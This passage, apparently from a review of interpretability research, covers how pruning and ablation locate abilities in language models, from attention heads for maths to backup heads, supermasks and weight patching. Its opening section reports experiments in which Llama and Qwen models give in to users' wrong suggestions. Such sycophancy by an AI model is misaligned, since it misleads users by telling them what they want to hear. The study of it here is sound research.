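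The researchers pruned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scoring the weights on 512 multiple-choice questions where the model had given in to the user. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user only doubted the right one. The benign data combined ordinary instructions with the same kind of questions, but without the user's suggestions or doubts. They spared the weights that mattered most for the benign data and deleted 1,000 of the rest, about one in ten million.

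This version of B-TAP ranks weights within each matrix and then picks the weights with the highest percentiles across all matrices. It therefore takes nearly the same share of weights from each matrix and can't show which layers sycophancy depends on most.

The table shows how often the models gave in to the user on new questions before and after the located weights were deleted, and after 1,000 random weights of matching size and location were deleted.

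| | Llama, intact | Llama, pruned | Llama, random | Qwen, intact | Qwen, pruned | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the scoring data | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| User objects to the model's answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| User gives an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 89.3% | 72.1% | 45.5% | 72.6% |

Deleting the weights reduced sycophancy even under kinds of pressure absent from the scoring data, but came far from eliminating it. General abilities changed little. The largest losses were about 4 percentage points, for Qwen on MMLU and on a programming test. The models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples in the prompt, so they hadn't simply stopped using the conversation.

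These tests alone would suggest that the 1,000 weights are specific to sycophancy. The study then tested the model with claims from reliable sources, such as textbooks and experts, which had not been used to choose the weights. It measured how far each claim moved the model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so going from 10% to 90% is a move of 4.4.

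| Who suggests which answer | Llama, intact | Llama, pruned | Qwen, intact | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, correct answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source, correct answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning weakened every kind of updating. In Llama, the effect of a correction from a reliable source fell by 53%, and the effect of a user's wrong suggestion fell by 35%. In Qwen, the corresponding falls were 25% and 42%. Neither model lost its sycophancy while keeping useful updating intact.

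The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 selected weights, 38.8% were also in the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Two sycophancy selections made with different examples shared 84.7% of their weights in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, so the overlap between the two behaviours is a little under half the overlap between repeated selections for sycophancy. A selection based on TriviaQA shared only about 1%. Some of the overlap may come from the multiple-choice format, which TriviaQA lacks, although the benign data should have protected many of the weights that the format requires.

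Pruning the same weights did not make either model less inclined to praise users' work, which is another behaviour that people call sycophancy. Qwen praised it slightly more often. The label therefore covers behaviours with different causes, and some of what it covers is part of a wider ability to respond to what others say.

Most of the weights selected for sycophancy were not among those selected for reliable sources. A further experiment could add corrections from reliable sources to the benign data, so that B-TAP spares the weights the model uses for them. If deleting the remaining selected weights still reduced sycophancy, at least part of sycophancy would be separable from useful updating.

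## How the answer depends on the size of the part removed

MathNeuro and B-TAP have to estimate how much each weight matters, but larger parts are few enough to test directly. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights but only 1,024 attention heads, so a researcher can switch off each head in turn and measure the damage. The result is less detailed, because each head has around a million weights of its own and the test doesn't show which of them matter. A search through heads also misses the feed-forward layers, even if the task depends on them just as much.

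### Finding the important heads with few runs

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for small sets of attention heads that a model needs for mathematics, programming, swearing or rhyming. The obvious way is to set each head's output to zero in turn and measure the model's accuracy on a set of problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, this takes 1,024 runs, one per head. A more careful search removes the head whose loss lowers accuracy the most, tests all the remaining heads again, and repeats this until it has removed five heads, which takes about 5,120 runs.

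Their own method switches off many heads in each run and afterwards identifies which ones caused any drop in accuracy. Suppose a model has eight heads and exactly one matters for arithmetic. The first run switches off heads 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third 1, 3, 5 and 7. If accuracy falls in the first and third runs but not in the second, head 3 must be the important one, because no other head was off in only those two runs. This takes three runs instead of eight, and ten runs could identify one head among 1,024.

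In a real model several heads matter, some more than others, and accuracy on a small set of problems is noisy. Bair and colleagues therefore write the accuracy yᵢ in run i as

yᵢ = b + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + noise,

where b is the intact model's accuracy, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in run i and 0 if it was on, and xⱼ is the change in accuracy from switching off head j. A hundred runs give 100 equations for 1,024 unknown effects, so infinitely many sets of effects would fit. To choose one, the researchers use the Lasso, a form of regression that minimises

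(1/2M) Σᵢ (error in run i)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|,

where M is the number of runs and λ is a constant. The second part adds a cost for every effect that isn't zero, so the regression explains the results with few heads. The heads with the most negative effects are the ones the task needs.

This works only if few heads matter, which Bair and colleagues call the sparsity assumption. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with k·ln(N/k), where N is the number of heads in the model and k is the number that matter. If five heads out of 1,024 matter, this is 5 × ln(1024/5), or about 27, times a constant. Doubling the number of heads in the model would add three or four to the 27. In practice, the researchers used 100 or 200 runs per task, partly because a model with half its heads off can't do anything. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths, they switched off about 20 heads (2%) in each run and balanced the runs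 so that each head was off about twice.

The method also assumes that the loss from removing several heads is about the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. If removing one head causes a loss of 10 percentage points and removing another causes a loss of 20, removing both should cause a loss of 30. As with single weights, this assumption fails when two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other. With 2% of heads off at a time, a given pair is off together in about one run out of 2,500, so 100 runs will almost never reveal such a pair. Removing the heads that the search finds does cause damage, but that is little evidence about heads the search may have missed.

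*ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates interactions between heads as well as their separate effects. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B on history questions from MMLU, interactions accounted for much more of the result in deep layers than in early ones, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Interactions seem to matter less for locating maths heads. Removing the five heads that ProxySPEX found with 500 runs lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.9 points, and removing the five that the simpler method found with 300 runs lowered it by 41.1. The comparison was uneven, because ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual number of runs but searched only three layers, which contained the two most important maths heads.

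### What a model loses with five heads

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, before and after Bair and colleagues switched off the five heads they had found for each task.

| | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, five heads off | MBPP, intact | MBPP, five heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
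| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | 58.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | 37.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

The average score on four general tests (HellaSwag, BoolQ, MMLU and the harder science questions) fell by at most 1.3 points without the maths heads and at most 3.7 without the programming heads. Removing five random heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by only 6 points. Replacing the maths heads' outputs with their averages did nearly as much damage as setting them to zero, so the loss isn't just caused by zero being an unusual output.

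Bair and colleagues emphasise that the heads were specific even though the search used no contrast dataset. However, they first excluded heads whose removal harmed many tasks, which partly serves the same purpose as a contrast dataset.

The maths results don't support their other conclusion, that larger models concentrate their abilities more, when each loss is measured as a share of the model's original accuracy. Among the Llama models, the share of GSM8K accuracy lost fell with size, from 69% at 1 billion parameters to 62% at 3 billion and 52% at 8 billion. Among the Qwen models, the middle-sized one lost the largest share. Even before pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored far below the 7-billion one on GSM8K, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability, such as the answer format, lowered its score.

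It was unclear from MathNeuro whether the models had lost the ability to calculate or only the ability to write out a solution. Bair and colleagues also tested their models on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations that need no written solution. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the heads they had found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on Arithmetic from 85.3% to 25.1%, so the model had lost more than its ability to write out steps. In Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the corresponding heads lowered accuracy only from 51.7% to 49.7%. The heads in this smaller model must help with some other part of GSM8K, such as reading the problem or setting out the solution.

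Choosing five heads leaves a margin for error. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off just two, L15H13 and L16H21 (layer and head, both counted from zero), lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points. The rest of the list is unreliable. After 100 runs, on average, only a third of the top five heads were also in the top five found by testing every head separately, and after 300 runs about half were. If each head is off in only two runs, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that some irrelevant head is off in the same two runs as an important one, in which case the regression can't separate their effects.

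The important heads aren't sufficient for the task either. In preliminary experiments, the models did badly when the researchers kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others.

### Heads that serve many tasks or one question format

The heads that Bair and colleagues set aside as "universal" are mostly in the first two layers. Without one of them, L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.2% on GSM8K and 0% on HumanEval, and its HellaSwag score fell from 79.3% to 30.0%. It often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over, and it answered every MBPP problem with the same function, which checks whether a number is prime. Its scores for swearing and rhyming hardly changed, though, so "universal" is a slight exaggeration. Another of these heads, L0H31, attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text.

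In the smaller Llama models, some heads handle a particular question format. Switching off head L0H14 in Llama 3.2 3B lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.4% to 23.7%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy also collapsed on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But the model did as well as before on the harder science questions, which are also multiple-choice, and lost only 1.3 points on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head processes the structure that MMLU and WMDP share. Someone who tested only those two benchmarks could have concluded that most of the model's factual knowledge depended on a single head.

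### Removing heads can improve a task

Removing some attention heads improves a model's performance on a particular task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. For every task, they switched off each head separately, took the ten whose removal helped most and tried all combinations of up to three of these. They then tested the best combination on questions not used in the search.

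Accuracy rose in all twelve model-task pairs. The largest gain was SmolLM3's on Arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%. On the same task, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3%, and Qwen2.5 3B from 89.5% to 90.9%. Gains on HellaSwag and BoolQ were between 1.3 and 2.5 points. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. For example, SmolLM3's 1.6-point gain on MBPP amounts to 8 problems out of 500.

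Nguyen and colleagues offer conflict between tasks as a possible explanation. Suppose two tasks share an input whose ideal coefficient is 0 for task A and 2 for task B. A model trained equally on both learns a coefficient of 1, which gives each task an average squared error of 1. If one head carries this input and nothing else the model needs, removing the head sets the coefficient to 0, which lowers the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

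The researchers proved that training can produce such a head in a much simplified attention model with three heads and three inputs. Training from small random weights concentrates each input in one head, and every head is equally likely to get it. The probability that neither of the other two inputs shares a head with the conflicting one is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. They don't claim that this explains the gains in real language models. Their main results cover only the task that guided each search, so those results don't show whether other tasks got worse, as the theory predicts.

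Because of such heads, a pruned model that keeps its accuracy may have lost some heads that raised it and others that lowered it.

### Removing neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed feed-forward neurons from versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in mathematics or programming. They ranked the neurons by selectivity:

(average activation on the task − average activation on the contrast data) / standard deviation over all prompts.

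The activations are absolute values, and the contrast data were questions about passages and everyday conversations. A neuron that averages 0.6 on maths problems and 0.2 on the contrast data, with a standard deviation of 0.2, has a selectivity of 2.

Removing the most selective 5% or so of neurons brought the models close to failing, and removing about 10% left them completely unable to do their task. Removing the least selective 10% did much less harm. The 7-billion-parameter maths model fell from 94.5% to 92.2% on GSM8K, and the programming model of the same size fell from 85.4% to 79.3% on HumanEval. Removing neurons at random did more harm than removing the least selective ones, but less than removing the most selective.

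Answers to the contrast prompts changed relatively little when the researchers removed the most selective neurons. They measured the change by how close the answers were in meaning to the original model's. This is a loose test, because a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one. They also computed selectivity only from the prompts, so the score reflects how the models process the problem statement more than how they solve the problem.

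The 10% figure doesn't measure how many neurons a model needs for mathematics. Han and colleagues scored neurons on pairs of nearly identical problems, and removing only 0.1% of neurons lowered accuracy on related tasks by about a quarter. The models and measures differ, but removing far fewer neurons can probably do similar damage if a more precise score is used to choose them.

Even the least selective neurons can be necessary for a model to end an answer properly. With 30% of its neurons removed, starting with the least selective, the larger maths model still got 68.7% of the problems right, but 99.7% of its answers failed to end properly. Most of these reached a complete solution and then kept repeating symbols or phrases, so scoring only the final number would miss the failure.

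### Removing experts

In some language models, each layer has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token. Each expert has about 25 million weights.

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (*Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, 2026) tested how many of these experts translation needs. They scored each expert by the average weight the router gives it while the model translates, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. They removed more from the middle layers than from the first and last layers, where the router's choices depend most on the language.

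Removing half of the experts, with no further training, lowered translation quality from 0.942 to 0.930 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. Removing 69% lowered it to 0.859. These scores are averages over translation in both directions between English and five languages. The researchers used two of the five, German and Japanese, along with Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, to choose which experts to remove. Quality held up about as well for the other three, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin.

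Martin and colleagues also chose which experts to keep for each of the four languages separately. When they removed three-quarters of the experts, the Jaccard overlap between two languages averaged 0.74, compared with 0.16 when they chose the same number of experts per layer at random. An overlap of 0.74 means that two languages share about 85% of their remaining experts. The researchers see this as evidence of a shared network for translation.

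Part of the overlap may come from English, because the researchers chose all four sets of experts using translation from the same English passages. Some of the shared experts could also be ones the model needs for any kind of text, since the researchers tested only translation. Removing the highest-scoring experts did more damage than removing random ones, which confirmed that the experts they kept were important.

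An expert, like a module, is also large enough for two languages to use different neurons within it and still appear to share it.

### Why maths can look both spread out and concentrated

The results for single weights and for heads seem to conflict. Christ and colleagues found maths-specific weights spread almost evenly over the layers, whereas two heads in neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B account for most of the damage that Bair and colleagues measured. Switching off a head is equivalent to zeroing the roughly half a million weights in the output projection that multiply the head's output. Five heads correspond to about 2.6 million weights, or 0.03% of the model, while MathNeuro's set for the same model could contain up to 1% of the weights.

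MathNeuro counts maths-specific weights, taking its candidates evenly from all layers, while Bair and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when a part is removed. Suppose a model adds two numbers using 200 neurons spread over 20 layers, with each neuron contributing a little to the answer, and a single attention head that supplies them with the second number. Counting these parts would suggest that addition is spread throughout the model. But the model would be unable to add without the head, even though removing any one neuron would hardly affect its answers.

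Some evidence suggests that the two maths heads work like this. Bair and colleagues point out that *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already identified both. L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) describes similar heads, which attend almost exclusively to the numbers and operators. In the layers with these heads, the numbers begin to appear in the input to the feed-forward part.

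The feed-forward neurons then seem to do much of the calculation. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* attributes arithmetic to many neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb. One neuron in layer 30, for example, makes the results "5", "005" and "05" more likely. If the heads don't pass on the numbers, these neurons can't produce the right answer, even though their own weights are intact.

Calculations would then have to go through the two heads, but the ability to calculate would also depend on many other parts of the model. This fits the finding that the task-specific heads can't perform the task by themselves. The explanation isn't certain, because an attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not everything it does with what it reads. It also applies only to models that have such heads. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top five heads for GSM8K and the top five for Arithmetic had none in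 common.

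## Which further tests a located set of weights must pass

The two maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B show that deleting part of a model can stop it from calculating even if other parts do most of the calculation. Deletion alone can't rule out other mistakes either.

### Putting the located weights back

A restoration test is the reverse of a deletion test. Researchers damage the whole model by pruning it, put back only the located weights, and check whether the ability returns. If the ability recovers much more than when they put back the same number of other weights instead, the located weights matter specifically for that ability.

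Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran this test on DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 100 classes, Zhang searched the unpruned model for a circuit, which here means a small set of internal units that still makes the same decisions about the class when all other units are held at their average activation. Each circuit contained, on average, about 15% of the model's units. Zhang then used Wanda to set 70% of the weights to zero, without recovery training, and restored removed weights that connect units inside a class's circuit.

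Restoring these weights, a few percent of the total, undid 93% of the damage, measured as the drop in the log-probability the model gave the class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or between random units undid at most 42%. For example, pruning reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the alligator circuit returned it to 92%. A stricter comparison used control weights from the same layers with similar Wanda scores. Restoring the circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring the control weights undid 8%.

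Zhang also chose which weights to restore using importance scores (Wanda and gradient) computed on images of the class. The best selection undid 65% of the damage, compared with 95% for the same number of weights from the circuit. Restoring the weights chosen by some gradient scores seemed to repair a class, but the model then also named that class for most photographs of other things. A restoration test therefore also needs examples where the right answer is something else.

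Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, tried restoration on the language model Llama 3 8B. They scored its weights on answers typical of one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types, using a score almost identical to Wanda's, and removed the lowest-scoring weights. On a personality questionnaire, the intact model came out as ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling, judging), and the copy pruned for INFP (introverted, intuitive, feeling, perceiving) came out as INFP. Ye and colleagues then restored one module at a time and repeated the questionnaire. The table shows how many answers fell on each side.

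| | Introverted / extraverted | Sensing / intuitive | Thinking / feeling | Perceiving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned for INFP | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
| Query projection of layer 0 restored | 11 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 17 / 2 |
| Gate projection of layer 3 restored | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
| Down projection of layer 25 restored | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

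Restoring most attention modules changed little, while restoring certain feed-forward modules moved some answers back towards the original type. Ye and colleagues conclude that the pruned model's personality depends on these feed-forward modules. However, the main results include no comparison with restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights. A gate projection in this model also has 3.5 times as many weights as a query projection, so restoring it undoes more of the pruning. The shift from feeling towards thinking may not be a return to the original personality either, because ENFJ and INFP are both feeling types.

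A more basic problem is that the restored weights are the ones that scored low on the INFP answers. The test therefore shows that removing them helped change the model's answers, but not that the remaining weights contained an INFP personality all along.

### When other parts take over

A part can matter for a task even if deleting it changes little, because other parts may make up for the loss. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed a large share of the attention heads from trained transformers without much loss of performance, and reduced some layers to a single head. This could be because most heads do nothing useful, or because heads can replace one another.

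Later work observed compensation directly. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how models recall facts and found that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another changes its output and offsets part of the effect. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and would be an obvious cause of backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that several families of models also compensate on ordinary text when a single attention head is ablated. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it required no backup, because the final normalisation layer rescales whatever remains after a deletion.

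The best-studied case is a task in which GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, known as name movers, help copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the two names' logits, the scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities. The margin is 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three name movers changes it by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads that compensate for the loss. Removing these together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

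A score computed on the intact model may not reveal such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and deletion effect as a part that does nothing. They therefore measure each head's deletion effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name mover heads, and rank the heads by the increase. A head whose effect grows from 0.02 to 0.50 would rank high, while one with an effect of 0.40 both times would not, even though the second head matters more in the intact model.

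With this ranking, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model and 50% for chance. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking identified the backups no better than chance, so the method depends on having the right first set. A pruning study could use it by deleting the located weights, scoring the rest again and looking for weights whose scores have risen.

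Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). Within this range, the contribution of most of the later components they tested was close to a straight line,

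contribution = a + γλ,

where a is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is the component's fixed response to it. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope works against the signal, so it contributes more to the right verdict when the signal weakens.

Suppose a component has a = 0.6 and γ = −0.6. It contributes 0 in the intact model, 0.3 with the signal at half strength and 0.6 with the signal gone. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would think a dormant backup had switched on. A real switch's contribution would stay near 0 until the signal fell below some threshold, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 Small task, where seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a line with a negative slope. The findings of Gong and colleagues don't depend on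 which explanation is right, because a component that responds in proportion to the signal can still contribute nothing in the intact model and be necessary after a deletion.

Compensation also makes it risky to compare models of different sizes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same kind of sentence to test six Pythia models, which share their training data and its order. They split the loss from removing heads that retrieve the right name into two parts:

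loss at the output = direct contribution removed − repair by the rest of the model.

Removing a direct contribution of 0.5 logits from the 410-million-parameter model slightly raised its margin, because the rest of the model compensated by about 0.55. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the same removal lowered the margin by about 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model has strong heads that normally suppress the predicted name, and they suppress it less when the retrieval heads are missing. The larger model has much less of this suppression to lose.

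The same damage can therefore look harmless in one model and serious in another. Bair and colleagues found that deleting a few heads does more harm in larger models for some tasks. This may be because larger models compensate less for the deletion, rather than because their abilities are more concentrated. The evidence that larger models compensate less comes from one narrow task, though Gupta and colleagues also observed this trend in the OPT models.

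### When the located neurons support a shortcut

Weights can score high on a dataset because of a quirk in its questions. If most film reviews in the dataset that contain the word "plot" happened to be negative, a model could do well by relying on that word. Deleting the weights that link "plot" to negative reviews would lower accuracy on those reviews, just as deleting the weights used to understand them would.

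Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that contribute strongly to confident predictions on one dataset but don't support reasoning that carries over to others. They scored neurons with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual value. This method suits confident predictions because the gradient at the actual value is often close to zero.

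Removing the neurons improved accuracy on six tests, including MMLU and BoolQ, in versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Removing random neurons barely improved it. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons had made the models rely on dataset-specific patterns. Weights that are specific to a dataset can therefore support a shortcut rather than a general capability. But the higher scores don't prove that every removed neuron supported a shortcut. Nguyen and colleagues also raised accuracy by removing attention heads, and suggested that the reason was a conflict between tasks.

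Testing on several datasets for the same ability helps to distinguish shortcuts from capabilities. If the weights support a shortcut that relies on a quirk of one dataset, deleting them should lower performance on that dataset and leave performance on the others unchanged, or even improve it. Deleting the weights MathNeuro located also lowered performance on three other maths datasets, though this test would miss a shortcut that relies on a quirk common to all the datasets.

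### Masks that build the function they seem to find

Some researchers train a mask instead of computing it from scores, adjusting which weights to keep until the masked model does well on the task. Such a mask can produce an ability that the original network never had. Suppose an untrained network has four random weights, 0.7, −0.3, 1.1 and −0.9, which all multiply the same input x and feed the same output. The network computes 0.6x. Keeping only −0.3 and 1.1 makes it compute 0.8x. Four weights allow 16 masks, and 20 weights allow over a million, so a large random network can come close to many different functions.

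*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) demonstrated this with image classifiers. The researchers trained a network, noted which weights had become large without changing sign, and kept only those weights in the untrained network, at their random starting values. The resulting network recognised 80% of handwritten digits and 24% of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Guessing would score 10% on either test. The paper calls such masks supermasks and describes masking as a form of training.

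Training the mask directly works better. One algorithm learns a probability for each weight, includes the weight with that probability and adjusts the probabilities to improve the network's answers. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that this algorithm reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that paper's own masks were the first to match the performance of a trained network. *Slot Machines* (2021) recounts that on the much harder ImageNet photographs, a masked, random ResNet-50 network did as well as the smaller, trained ResNet-34. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) extended the approach to transformers for translation.

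None of these networks had the ability before masking, so the masking created it. If a language model with a trained mask solves arithmetic problems, the intact model may therefore use different weights for arithmetic. Masks from one-shot scores, such as Wanda or weight times gradient, are less prone to this problem because they come from a single measurement of the existing model, without a search for combinations of weights that happen to solve the task. Researchers choose only a few settings, such as the sparsity or the K in MathNeuro, though trying many values and reporting the best one amounts to a small search.

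One check for trained masks is to repeat the training on a copy of the model with random or shuffled weights. If the result is almost as good, the mask is weak evidence of what the original model learned. Another precaution is to train the mask to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang did this for the alligator and other circuits, because a mask trained on the correct labels could score well by fixing errors that the intact model makes. The restoration test then checked the circuits against a criterion that the mask training had not optimised for.

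### Pruning also changes what is left

When researchers study the inside of a pruned model to learn how the original works, their findings may not hold for the original. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* compared intact and pruned models by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The study counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the other model's dictionary were each other's closest match and pointed in similar directions.

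When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth did. Wanda preserved 85.2% and 35.1%, respectively, at the same sparsity. The researchers suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many computations share, while rare features depend on weights that fewer computations share. A list of features from a pruned model would then contain too many specialised ones and too few general ones.

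A feature's survival after pruning doesn't show how important it is. When the researchers disabled features one at a time, disabling the 100 best-preserved features changed the model's predictions about as much as disabling the 100 worst-preserved (the difference was at most 1.2%). The number of surviving features also didn't track how well the pruned model worked. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved 66.9% of the features and magnitude pruning 52.1%, but the model pruned with Wanda had worse perplexity (822 against 333).

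The matching is also uncertain. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features. The comparisons between intact and pruned models gave much higher figures, possibly because both autoencoders started from the same values. Rare features receive fewer updates during training, so some may match only because they stayed close to that common start. Repeating the comparison with different starting values would show how much of the difference between rare and frequent features remains.

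Recovery training changes the model further. Zhang fine-tuned an unpruned copy of DeiT-III and found that most measures of its neurons and features shifted at least as much as they did from pruning. A study that compares a pruned, retrained model with the original therefore needs an unpruned model with the same extra training as a control.

### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where causal tracing had the largest effects were no guide to which layer's weights to edit when changing a fact. Causal tracing is used to locate a fact in a model by disrupting the model's processing of it, restoring the original activations in one place and measuring how far the correct answer returns.

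The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information in another. Suppose layer 5 adds a signal for "Paris" to the token's vector. An edit to layer 20 could cancel that signal and add one for "Rome", even if layer 20 played no part in the original fact. The success or failure of an edit therefore doesn't show whether the edited layer held the information. The fine-tuning experiment by Bhandari and colleagues has the same limitation.

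### What the located weights compute

Two methods from 2026 try to find out what a set of weights contributes, in addition to whether the model needs it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, such as writing everything in capital letters. The two versions have the same architecture, so the researchers could copy the weights of a single neuron or attention head from the trained model into the base model. They then checked for an internal signal that the trained model produces in response to the instruction. The share restored is

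(signal in patched model − signal in base model) / (signal in trained model − signal in base model).

If the signal is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained one and 0.3 after patching, the copied weights restored 25% of the difference.

For comparison, the researchers copied only activations, not weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the task with capital letters, copying activations identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified mainly neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers infer that early neurons carry much of what training added and that the heads gather and pass on the resulting signal.

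Copying each neuron's weights separately takes about 20 days for Llama 2 13B, so the researchers also estimated the effects by multiplying each weight change by the gradient, which took 28 seconds. But the estimated and measured lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared only 49% of their entries in that model, compared with 80% in the 3-billion-parameter one. This comparison is one of the few direct tests of how well a gradient score ranks neurons in large models. Weight patching can only locate what changed between two versions of a model, so it can't find an ability that the base model already has in full.

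Parameter decomposition needs only one model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from the idea that a single weight may be the wrong unit to study. Consider a matrix that turns inputs x₁ and x₂ into the outputs 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. One can split it into two simpler parts:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Part that reads the sum of the inputs | 2(x₁ + x₂) | 2(x₁ + x₂) |
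| Part that reads their difference | x₁ − x₂ | −(x₁ − x₂) |
| Whole matrix | 3x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ |

If one task needs the sum and another needs the difference, the two tasks use separate parts of the matrix, but all four weights belong to both parts. Setting any weight to zero would damage both tasks, so no mask over individual weights could separate them.

The method of Bushnaq and colleagues learns to split every weight matrix into simple parts of this kind, each of which responds to one combination of inputs and produces one pattern of outputs. The parts must add up to the original weights. For any given text, as few parts as possible should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should leave the model's predictions intact. During training, an algorithm searches for the combinations whose removal damages the predictions most. This guards against calling two parts unnecessary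 just because they cancel each other, since removing only one would change the output.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Some of the parts had recognisable roles. One pair, for example, detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Many parts in the attention layers were spread over several heads, so a search through individual heads could have missed them. As a proof of concept, the researchers also used the decomposition to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts words for emotions. The pruning studies have mostly used models roughly the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 120 times as many parameters as this model.
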